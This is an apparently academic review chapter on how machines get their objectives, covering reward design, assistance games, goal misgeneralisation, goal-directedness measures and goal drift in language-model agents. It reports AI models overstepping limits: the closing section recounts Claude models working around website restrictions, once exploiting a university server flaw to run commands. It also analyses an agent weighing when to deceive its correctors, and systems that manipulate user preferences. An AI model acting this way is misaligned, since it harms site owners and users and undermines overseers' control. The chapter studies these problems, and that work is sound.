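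## Giving machines their objectives, from Wiener to learning by interaction

An infant who reaches for the wrong hiding place fails by its own standard, because it wanted the toy, whereas a machine that goes wrong usually fails by its owner's standard. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that owners might discover too late that their machines had been working toward something other than what they wanted. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money after factory machinery kills his son.

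Wiener concluded that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we need to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This assumes that people can put a complete purpose into a machine before it does anything.

Wiener's own examples include draughts programs of the time, which chose moves by weighing such things as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. The more advanced ones also adjusted these weights to fit the pattern of wins in records of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of this, they could beat their programmers. The programmer had supplied the aim of winning, but the program worked out from past games how much a piece was worth.

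The warning also applies mainly to machines that work too fast for people to correct. Wiener thought of human action as feedback. A factory owner who checked the sales figures every week could cut production long before going bankrupt, even if he had described his purpose badly at the start.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, divide the task of giving a machine a goal into three steps. People have to work out what they want, convey it to the machine, and get the machine to translate it into the right actions. The factory owner may have failed at the first step, if he never thought about unsold bottles, or at the second, if he assumed the machine would stop. Korinek and Balwit add that we cannot cleanly separate these steps in practice. The owner may find out what he wanted only when he sees the full warehouse, as Dewey's house-builder might discover a wish for a garden while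 looking at sites.

### Why the reward counts as outside the agent

Reinforcement learning gives a machine its objective as a number. At each step the learning system, called the agent, observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, which may be negative. It learns to maximise its total reward over time. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, describes an office robot that earns 1 point for each drink can it collects and loses 3 if its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it. The chapter also states the "reward hypothesis", that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising expected total reward.

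The chapter places the source of the reward outside the agent, even if the robot computes the reward with a circuit in its own body. Whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, including a robot's motors and sensors and an animal's muscles and skeleton. The reward must also belong to the environment because it defines the task. If the robot could award itself a million points at will, it would have no reason to look for cans. Sutton and Barto conclude in *Reinforcement Learning*, their lecture slides for the book, that a goal must be outside the agent's direct control and is therefore outside the agent.

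The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control and doesn't depend on physical location or knowledge. A robot may know exactly how its reward works and still find the task hard, just as we can understand how a Rubik's cube works without being able to solve it.

So reinforcement learning doesn't support the external view, although its textbook places the goal outside the agent. The circuit that counts cans is inside the robot but outside its learning program, so whether someone calls it internal depends on which of the two they are studying. The substitution test gives the same result either way, because altering the circuit would change what the robot learned to collect.

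An agent can also influence its reward without being able to set it at will, as the cleaning robot does when it switches off its camera. The mathematics allows this because switching off the camera is another action that earns a reward.

A reward is only a number and doesn't specify which state of the world the agent is trying to bring about. Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, define a goal as a set of world states an agent desires to achieve through its own action. By this definition, a sunny day is a wish rather than a goal, because nobody can bring it about. They conclude that we cannot define a goal by the agent alone or the environment alone, which is very close to the content reading of the interaction claim.

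Rolf and Asada also proved that we can rewrite any reward function so that the reward falls as the distance grows between a goal set by the situation and the outcome of the agent's action. When a robot reaches for a cup, for example, the distance is the gap between its hand and the cup. The formula also needs a term for the situation and a term for the action. Because this works for every reward function, being able to describe a system this way is not evidence that it has a goal, and a defender of the observer view could cite the proof as support.

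### The reward that fed the agent best

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, used simulations to test whether designers get the best results by rewarding exactly what they want. Each agent learned from a reward, but the researchers judged its whole life by a separate fitness score.

In their hungry-thirsty task, the agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food is always available in one corner and water in another. These corners differ between simulated worlds but stay the same throughout a life. Eating relieves hunger for one step, and every step without hunger adds 1 to fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step, so it takes about ten steps on average to return.

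Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. Some depended only on hunger, which translated the fitness score directly into a reward. Many of the others led the agent to eat more. The best one gave the agent −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1 when it was fed but thirsty, and 0.5 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty. A hungry agent therefore lost an extra 0.04 if it was also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only one included a penalty for thirst. Other reward functions made relief from thirst so valuable that the agent kept drinking and ate too little.

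An agent rewarded only for eating can still learn to drink if it cannot eat while thirsty. But the reward comes only after the agent has gone to the water, drunk, crossed to the food and eaten. A small penalty for thirst makes the benefit of drinking immediate. The right size for the penalty depends on the agent's world. If thirst did not prevent eating, the penalty would only send the agent on pointless trips to the water.

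The best reward also depends on the agent's limitations. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues simulated a bird that searches three corridors for a worm it cannot detect from a distance. Whenever the bird eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. When rewarded only for eating, the bird ate about one worm in 10,000 steps, while a bird that acted at random ate about 60. The bird ate about 409 with the best reward function the researchers found, which gave a modest reward for eating and a much larger one for doing things the bird had not done recently.

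The hunger-only reward failed because the bird planned as if its current observations were all it needed to predict where food would be, so it kept expecting worms where it had found them before. A reward for novelty made it move on. Singh and colleagues point out that a reward for fitness alone would suffice if an agent could learn for long enough in a stable world, by a method sure to find the best behaviour.

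The textbook advises rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program that earns points for capturing pieces might capture them and lose the game. The agents that drank too much made the same kind of mistake. But the experiments show that a designer sometimes has to take this risk, because an agent rewarded only for the aim itself may achieve less of it than one that moves at random.

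The results support the interaction claim because they are good evidence that the most useful inner reward depends on the agent and its surroundings together. A defender of the internal view can reply that each agent's reward function stayed the same throughout its life. The fitness score never changed either, and the experimenters chose it.

### Leaving the objective with the person

Another approach is to leave the objective with a person and have the machine find out what it is. In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same surroundings and share a reward function, but at the start only the person knows the goal that the reward depends on. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with training AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, where a system can raise its score by misleading the raters. In an assistance game, the machine's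 score depends on the person's actual goal, so a good rating for unhelpful work does not raise that score.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses the example of a person and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks, where only the person knows which shape to build. The person places the first block, and the robot updates its estimate of which shape is the goal. Suppose the robot considers the shapes equally likely, and people start with this block in 80% of attempts at the first shape and 20% of attempts at the second. The probability of the first shape then rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If people started with this block only when building the first shape, it would rise to 1. What the robot can learn from a block therefore depends on what the person would have done with a different goal, and a person who understands this can choose a block that distinguishes the two shapes.

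Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger assistance game in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. One player had to build a particular house, but the assistant could not see which one, and there were more than 10^400 possible goals. A simulated person working alone completed about 71% of the house with 200 building actions. With the assistant's help, the pair completed about 80%, and the person used 158 building actions. The assistant also reduced the number of actions that real players needed. Once, it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

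Interaction does not automatically reveal everything an assistant needs. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a person and an assistant who play many rounds together. The assistant sees the person's actions but not the facts the person is acting on. They found efficient methods by which the two can eventually earn, on average, at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best possible pair of strategies would earn. They also proved that guaranteeing a larger share in every such game is computationally intractable, though particular games may be much easier.

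In assistance games, the machine gets its objective by dealing with someone, but this supports only the evidence reading of the interaction claim, in which interaction reveals a goal that already exists. In the Minecraft game, the computer picked the house before anybody placed a block. The assistant learned about this goal through the interaction, but building the house did not change it. The model does not cover a player who comes to prefer a different roof halfway through.

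### When the machine changes what the person wants

People change their minds, and a machine that learns from them can be one of the causes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended the mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover such changes. In their model, the reward depends on the person's current state of mind, θ, which the machine's actions can alter. The same person may therefore score the same event differently at different times.

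In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. By his original preferences, each step of conspiracy material is worth −100. The first step turns him into a believer, and from then on he values each further step at +100. Leaving him alone is worth 0 while he has his original preferences. If every step counts as Bob sees it at the time, showing him the material for H steps is worth

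−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

Over five steps this comes to 300, so the system does better by converting Bob, as it does over any period longer than two steps. By his original preferences, the same five steps are worth −500. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have much the same incentive, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

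The system could instead use Bob's initial preferences throughout. That protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. But if he already believes in them, by that standard the system should keep supplying them indefinitely, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

We can't conclude from the numbers that Bob's original preferences are the real ones. The same numbers could describe a child who hates the first piano lesson and comes to love playing, and many people would then think the later preferences deserved more weight. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that the influence can look desirable in a different story with the same structure. They compared eight ways of defining what the system should aim for, and each either allowed influence that people would object to or was so cautious that the system would often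 do nothing.

The case of Bob also undermines the boundary that Sutton and Barto drew. They placed the reward outside the agent so that the agent could not set it at will. If the reward comes from Bob's opinions, the system still cannot set it at will, but it can change those opinions and thus how he scores everything it does afterwards. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) therefore treats the problem as measuring and governing how AI systems affect the way people form preferences, as well as matching the preferences they already have.

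This supports the interaction claim better than the assistance games do, because Bob's dealings with the machine partly shape what he wants. But it gives no reason to think that purposes formed this way are good.

### Human purposes and robot desires

Some researchers use "purpose" to mean what people want from a machine, as distinct from what the machine pursues. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) is about robots that explore without an assigned task and reward themselves for finding something new or surprising. Such a robot may learn a lot that is useless to its owner, or explore where it shouldn't, such as in a visitor's bag.

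Their framework has three levels. A purpose belongs to the designer or user, who might want fruit sorted into different containers. The robot's "desire" is its representation of that purpose, which has to be general enough to apply in any kitchen. In a particular kitchen, the desire leads to a specific goal, such as bananas in the basket and pineapples in the case. A desire that designers build in, like keeping the battery charged, is a "need", and one that the robot learns from its users is a "mission".

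The framework separates two problems. The robot's desire may not match the person's purpose, or it may match but lead to the wrong goal in an unfamiliar kitchen. The second problem resembles Leontiev's account of how a need acquires an object, but a robot whose mission is to sort fruit has far more direction than a hungry puppy that has never tasted meat. Baldassarre and colleagues also say that a robot can learn a mission only with guidance from some criterion that its designers built in.

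Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, proposes nearly the opposite, an agent that does better by not learning its purpose. The agent can use a hidden scoring function to rate possible situations but cannot examine it, and it loses points for any knowledge it gains about that function. When people correct the agent's behaviour, they reveal something about what it was supposed to do, so corrections lower its score. Garcia argues that the agent will therefore work out what its designers intend and behave so that they have nothing to correct, even if the hidden function has little to do with their intentions.

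Suppose the agent can earn 10 points by exploiting a flaw in the hidden function or 5 by doing what people want, and it loses 8 points if it is corrected. If people are certain to notice the exploit, the agent nets only 2 points from it, so it does what they want. If the agent has a 90% chance of hiding the exploit, it nets 9.2 points on average and does better by deceiving them. Garcia's answer is to increase the penalty for being corrected. Here the penalty would have to be above 50 points, or above 500 if the agent had a 99% chance of hiding the exploit. The better an agent is at deception, the larger the penalty has to be, which makes it harder to accept Garcia's claim that the method becomes more reliable as agents become more intelligent.

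Garcia tested none of this, arguing that no agent yet understood other minds well enough. Garcia also concedes that the agent's best strategy might be to change what people intend, as in the case of Bob. If the design worked, the agent's behaviour would depend mainly on the people able to correct it. Under the substitution test, replacing them with people who wanted something else would change what the agent pursued, a result that supporters of the external view would welcome.

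### Ends that nobody asked for

A machine may also come to pursue things that nobody included in its objective. Researchers call aims such as acquiring resources or staying in operation "instrumental goals" because they are useful for many other ends. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains them with Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts, which resembles Kant's contrast between the tree and the watch. Fourie regards AI systems as complicated artefacts whose ends come from design, training and use.

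Aristotle called something hypothetically necessary if an end requires it, as cutting wood requires a saw to be hard. Fourie argues that instrumental goals often arise in this way. The can-collecting robot gets no reward for recharging, but over a long day it can collect more cans if it returns to its charger. Others may arise by accident, when training, users and equipment combine in a way nobody intended. Fourie concludes that we should manage instrumental goals as normal features of advanced systems and not expect technical fixes to eliminate them.

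This conclusion is stronger than the argument for it. Fourie says that an end makes certain conditions necessary over long periods and in particular environments, so changing the period or the environment can remove the necessity. The robot would no longer need to go to the charger if the office staff swapped its battery every hour. On Fourie's account, then, an instrumental goal depends on the surroundings as well as on the imposed end, which fits the interaction claim rather well.

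*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) asks whether a machine could acquire its direction without anyone stating an objective. It uses "drive" for whatever determines whether an agent continues, stops or changes what it is doing. In the experiment, very simple controllers take turns steering a simulated body around a virtual Petri dish. Each has a limited lifetime, which runs down twenty times more slowly near food. When one expires, a mutated copy of a surviving controller takes over the body. No controller receives a reward or any information about how long it has left.

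At first, a rough guidance signal brought the body close to the food. Shkolnikov had expected the controllers to learn to steer by their sensors, but they evolved a constant backward push that held the body just inside the feeding area. A steering program that Shkolnikov wrote by hand did better, so selection had produced a worse solution that was easier to find. When Shkolnikov made the guidance signal out of date, the constant push no longer worked well, and the controllers evolved to use their sensors. In three runs, they kept the body near food for 68%, 74% and 86% of the time, compared with 40.5% for the best constant push.

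Shkolnikov then moved the food to a source that had previously been useless. Controllers that could continue evolving kept the body near the new source 80%, 54% and 72% of the time, compared with 43%, 17% and 20% for those that could no longer change. This substitution in the surroundings changed what the population pursued over many lifetimes, as the origin reading would predict.

But the experimenter had built an objective into the rules of survival, so nobody had to state one. Shkolnikov acknowledges that persistence serves as a fitness criterion for the population, although no individual controller receives it. The experiment is also very small, with three runs per condition and controllers of at most twenty parameters. Shkolnikov proposes combining such a drive with a language model that would do the reasoning, but has not tested this. The combined system could carry bad habits from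 one task to the next, and Shkolnikov wants the limits on its authority kept outside the parts it can adapt.

### What else a designer has to specify

If the interaction claim is true, a designer who writes down a reward function has specified only part of the objective. The surroundings also matter. A thirst penalty of 0.04 suited a world where thirst prevented eating, and Shkolnikov's rule of survival produced a backward push in one dish and steering in another. So the designer also has to specify where the system will learn and work, or at least test it in the range of conditions it will meet. (Even then, a trained system may turn out to pursue something that only coincided with the intended end, a problem known as goal misgeneralisation.)

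The designer also has to decide who can correct the system, how quickly, and what it will learn from a correction. Wiener's factory owner needed sales figures in time to act on them, and the Minecraft assistant needed to treat one broken block as information about the whole wall. Finally, the designer has to limit what may change. A designer might let a recommender system learn Bob's tastes but forbid it from choosing material for its effect on those tastes. Stating such a rule precisely is hard, since almost anything Bob reads may affect him a little.

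Someone who thinks that objectives come from designers can accept all this as good engineering and still object that it presupposes a fixed standard. A designer needs a standard to judge whether one environment or kind of feedback is better than another. Singh and colleagues used a fitness score, Laidlaw and colleagues used the finished house, and Shkolnikov used time spent near food. If the standard had changed along with the system, none of them could have said whether the system had improved.

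This objection is correct about testing, but it does not refute the interaction claim. The standard determines which results count as success, while the claim is about what makes it true that a system is pursuing one end and not another. Singh and colleagues could judge every agent by how much it ate, even though some agents mostly pursued water. The standard also needs to stay fixed only during the comparison. Dewey would add that people can revise it afterwards based on what they have learned, as the factory owner would after seeing the unsold bottles.

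The harder problem is that using the machine may by then have changed the people who revise the standard. Writing the standard down beforehand protects it from the machine's influence, but also prevents it from reflecting anything worthwhile that people learn in the meantime. People may also disagree about the standard from the start. Korinek and Balwit describe a social network whose recommendation system keeps users engaged but also makes politics more polarised. The system meets its operator's standard but not society's, and knowing exactly how the system and its users affect each other would not settle which standard the designer should have used.

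## Looking for the goal of a trained system

Even if people agree on a standard, write it down correctly and train a machine by it, the machine may come to pursue something else. The designer's aim is distinct from the reward used in training, and the trained system's goal may differ from both. That goal may also differ from what the system brings about, since some of its effects are accidental. In goal misgeneralisation, the system stays competent when conditions change but turns out to be pursuing the wrong goal.

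### The coin and the end of the level

An early demonstration used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave their agent 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still coped well with enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

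The designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for exactly that, so they had not misstated the objective. The agent also picked up many coins that happened to lie in its path. *CoinRun* (2023), an independent repetition, reports that its agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference could easily have come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

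By the substitution test, the trained agent's goal belongs to the agent, because moving the coin did not change where the agent went. But the surroundings in training had helped determine that goal. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at going for it, although the reward was the same. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to produce an agent that could find them anywhere. The origin reading of the interaction claim would predict this.

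The wrong goal can survive training if it barely lowers the average score. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one level out of a thousand, and an agent that always runs right misses it there. That agent averages 9.99 points per level, compared with 10 for a perfect coin-seeker, so training barely favours the coin-seeker. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training that approximately maximises average reward can fail in this way if such levels are rare enough. It also proves that a method that concentrates on the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score is robust to the problem. In the example, the shortfall is 10 points however rare the level is, though training must include such levels.

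A state that evaluates outcomes may be a poor guide to what a system pursues, even if it helped to train the system. Langosco and colleagues also looked inside the agent, which had an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. Training used the critic's estimates to improve the actor. Someone looking for an inner representation of the goal might start with the critic, whose estimates were highest when the agent was beside the end wall. A visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

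In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether they wanted it to find lines or yellow things. The training reward was consistent with either goal, because every line in training was yellow.

### An engine and its object as one system

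In 2020 the researcher Alex Flint proposed a definition of an "optimizing system" that does not require us to say which part of the system has the goal. An optimizing system is a physical system that tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so after disturbances. The system includes both the engine that does the work and the object it works on. For example, the builders, bricks and blueprint on a building site together form an optimizing system. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, the builders rebuild it and still finish the house.

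Flint's clearest example is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate, x, and tries to make (x² − 2)² as small as possible by repeatedly moving x a little way downhill. With a step size of 0.05, the rule is

new x = x − 0.05 × 4x(x² − 2).

Starting from 1, the program's estimates are 1.2, 1.334 and 1.393, and they settle at 1.414. If someone changes the estimate to 1.8 while the program is running, the next two values are 1.354 and 1.399, and the program still settles at 1.414. Most programs would not recover from such a change. The basin does not include every starting value. From −1, the program goes to −1.414, whose square is also 2, and from 5 the estimates jump further and further away.

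If we change the constant 2 to 3, the program settles at 1.732 just as reliably. Where it settles depends on the constant, much as the heated room's temperature depended on its dial. Flint calls a system retargetable if a tiny change can give it a different target without making it less robust. A robot that moves a vase is retargetable, because changing a few memory cells could send the vase elsewhere. A ball in a valley is not retargetable, while a tree is somewhere in between, since changing the shape of its leaves would mean altering the genes in all its cells.

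Flint argues that we cannot divide a tree into an engine that does the optimising and an object that it acts on. Flint also compares asking whether the liver does the optimising in a person trying to make money to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. These arguments work for trees and livers, but the square-root program has one part that fixes the target and another that moves toward it. Flint allows for this difference by treating the separation between engine and object as a matter of degree. The internal view could then be right about the program and wrong about the tree.

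Critics have objected that the definition covers too much, as they have with biological accounts of goals as attractors. A metal bar that is hot at one end evens out its temperature from almost any starting point, but nobody thinks it is trying to. Flint accepts that a ball rolling into a valley fits the definition, but only weakly, since a barrier would stop it. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers would let the system recover from many more kinds of disturbance.

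The choice of description is a harder problem. Suppose a program only sets a variable to zero, repeatedly. If we describe it as having a thousand such variables, the set of possible starting points becomes enormous while the target stays the same size, so the program looks like a very powerful optimiser. Requiring the simplest description may not solve this, because two observers may disagree about which one is simplest. The definition is also hard to apply to an agent that wants to travel as fast as possible, because no speed counts as reaching its goal.

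Gordon Worley, in *The Purpose of Purpose*, connects the idea with cybernetics, identifying purpose with feedback that aims at a target. He holds that the sensor, the controller and the system they regulate create this target together, which is close to the constitution reading of the interaction claim. A trained network may have no such feedback when it runs, but Worley replies that the feedback happened during training. That explains how the CoinRun agent came to have a purpose, but not why it had that particular one. In training, the agent never reached the coin without reaching the end of the level, so the feedback fitted both goals equally well.

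### How well a supposed goal predicts

An agent that misses the coin may have the wrong goal, or it may be incompetent. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues used an agent's path through a small grid world to estimate how likely it was that the agent was pursuing some goal rather than following a fixed pattern of behaviour. When the goal moved and the agent went competently to the goal's old location, they estimated a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck after starting somewhere new.

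*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of comparison into a score. Rajcic and Søgaard's mouse and cheese example comes from this paper. In the simplest case, the cheese is to the left or the right, and the mouse chooses a direction. The hypothesis is that the mouse pursues the cheese with whatever level of competence best fits its behaviour. The score is the average logarithm of the probability of the mouse's actual choices under this hypothesis, minus the same average if each choice were a coin toss.

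If the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time, the best-fitting version of the hypothesis also gives that choice a probability of 0.9, and the score is

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 = −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37.

The unit is the nat, which measures information using natural logarithms. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the maximum of 0.69, one that goes 80% of the time gets 0.19, and one that chooses at random gets 0.

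Now suppose the cheese is always on the left. The hypothesis that the mouse wants to be on the left then predicts the same choices as the hypothesis that it wants cheese, so it also scores 0.37. More trials of the same kind will never separate the two hypotheses. We have to change the environment, for example by putting the cheese on a random side in each trial. If the mouse wants cheese, "cheese" still scores 0.37 and "left" falls to 0. If it wants to be on the left, the scores are reversed.

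Moving the cheese permanently to the right would not work as well. The measure gives a high score to any agent whose success or failure is predictable, so a mouse that reliably avoids cheese scores as high as one that reliably finds it. A mouse that kept going left would still score 0.37 for "cheese" because it would miss the cheese 90% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues mention that giving negative scores to agents that do worse than chance would fix this.

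MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. With a flexible enough set of possible goals, any agent that behaves predictably gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. Measuring how far a language model aims at producing the text it produces would therefore tell us little. A low score may only mean that nobody thought of the right goal. They conclude that the score measures evidence of goal-directedness, which makes it a good fit for the evidence reading of the interaction claim.

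### A measurement relative to a model

The measure is based on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, in which we treat a complicated thing as if it had beliefs and goals. This is justified if it helps us predict what the thing does. Rajcic and Søgaard use the same idea to argue against the measure. They read Dennett as saying that several descriptions of one system can be equally good if each predicts well in its own context. Anyone who treats a score of 0.37 as the amount of some property in the mouse has therefore unknowingly abandoned Dennett's position.

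Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the measure leaves out other agents. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each has to consider what the other will do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese might be bluffing, or it might have a poor sense of smell. Models that allow for this mutual influence quickly become too large to compute.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system will reveal much about its goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another network to predict each one's task from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because networks can do the same task with very different weights. The experiment only weakly supports such a general conclusion. The small networks just sorted data points into groups, which is hardly pursuing a goal,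 and their weights may contain information that this method could not extract.

The paper's argument about content is better. A mouse might learn to look for cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow, so what it is looking for depends partly on what the yellow things around it are. The paper also suggests studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges when several simulated agents interact. This is closer to the view that goals reside in the activity between an agent and its surroundings than the paper's title suggests.

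One reply to their main argument is that a relative measurement can still be accurate. A train's speed depends on what we measure it against, but everyone who measures it against the platform should get the same answer. As with the zebrafish larva and the dot, the CoinRun agent's behaviour showed whether its goal was "the coin" or "the end of the level" once the coin had moved. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures have practical value if researchers state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings. Dennett himself thought it an objective matter whether a system's behaviour has a pattern that the intentional stance can predict. The observer view is stronger when no available test separates two goals, because the choice is then up to the observer.

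### Effort, ability and a useless key

Language models, which learn from large amounts of text, make it easy to assign a goal, because a user can simply write it down. If the model then does badly, it may lack the ability, or it may not be using the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated these possibilities by first testing each model on parts of a task. From the results they estimated R*, the score it would get on the whole task if it used its abilities fully. If R is its actual score and R₀ is the score from random choices, then

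goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using imprecise measurements. Suppose random choices give towers averaging 15 centimetres, the model's measuring skill would allow an average of 17, and its towers average 16.5. It has gained 1.5 of the 2 centimetres available, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring skill allows.

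Most of the eight models that Everitt and colleagues tested in early 2025 scored below 1. They often measured each block too few times, although they took more measurements when finding a block's height was the whole task. Encouraging them to try harder helped only somewhat. Current models are much more capable, so these scores don't apply to them, but the distinction between effort and ability still matters. The formula treats the assigned goal as the relevant one, but a model that measures too little may either lack direction or be competently pursuing another goal, such as finishing quickly.

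In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model's behaviour and examined its internal states. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, move through mazes to a marked goal square. Some mazes contained a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward it. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions.

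They then trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and placed the goal, on average, less than two squares from its true position. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right in the reconstructed maze. Many of its mistakes therefore look like attempts to reach the goal using an inaccurate internal map.

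This is better evidence about inner states than Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment, but encoding the goal square's location is different from aiming for it. The model's internal activity also contained some information about the walls, which were not its goal. To test whether the inner map causes the moves, the researchers replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a maze in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing it in a single layer had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they replaced it in every layer at once, either where the model read the maze or just before it gave its move. Replacing it where the model reads the maze is much like showing it another maze, so the experiment does not establish that the inner map causes the moves.

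### Keeping a goal over a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. They put language models in charge of an imaginary investment fund, with standing instructions such as to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The models then received news of more profitable rivals and emails from unhappy investors, but nobody told them to change the goal. All four models drifted to some extent. The best kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words.

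On a scale of drift from 0 to 1, models given simple instructions to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when pressured to reduce emissions. With the goals reversed, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Arike and colleagues followed Dennett in studying only behaviour, and made no claims about the models' internal states.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that newer models hardly drifted under the same pressure. But when these models took over from an older one that had already drifted, several continued its drift. GPT-5.1 was the only model tested that resisted consistently. Most models recovered in a simulated hospital, where the task was to put patients in order, so the effect of the older model's record also depended on the setting.

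Menon and colleagues also ran an experiment very close to a substitution test. A model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then changed the goal in its standing instructions to minimising emissions, but left the record of its earlier decisions in place. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, but a version of Sonnet that reasoned before answering usually did.

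The models thus pursued goals that depended on the instructions in some cases and on the record of past actions in others. Both are outside the network's weights, but the weights, shaped by training, determine how the model responds to each. The goal comes largely from outside the agent if we count only the weights as the agent, but it is inside if we also count the text the model is working from. McShea and Babcock's warning that "internal" and "external" mean nothing until someone names the system applies here too. The models that failed to switch may also not have noticed the new instructions.

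Some apparent drift was probably confusion about the goal. GPT-5-mini kept to its goal consistently when its instructions specified whether it should also reinvest money already in shares, but not fully when they left this unclear.

Training can also make some goals easier to hold than others. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) describes agents that wrote software under a rule favouring one value over another, such as efficiency over security. The agents broke some rules much more readily than others. The study identifies three factors: how well a rule fits the model's own values, how much pressure the model is under, and how much text has accumulated.

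A model may learn to value something other than what its designers meant to reward. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that training on feedback may reward work for looking correct, whether or not it completes the task. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites studies in which further training on one narrow kind of material, such as harmful advice, left a model misbehaving much more broadly. This broader misbehavior is harder to describe than the CoinRun agent's mistake because the model may not be pursuing any single new goal.

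### Unintended actions on real websites

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company described most of this behaviour as persistence, in which a model that could not finish a task as given worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, after a university's online tool returned an error, the model found a flaw that let it run commands on the university's server and completed its calculations that way.

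Reaching the same result by another route after an obstacle is good evidence of goal-directed behaviour, but it is less clear what the goal was. The model's goal may have been only to complete the calculations, or it may have learned a general habit of getting around obstacles. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is removing or fixing training environments that rewarded models for working around the limits of their tools. Some of the other incidents look more like mistakes. One model submitted a form it should have left unsent, apparently because it expected another confirmation page. Anthropic inferred the models' motives from transcripts and said its view might change.

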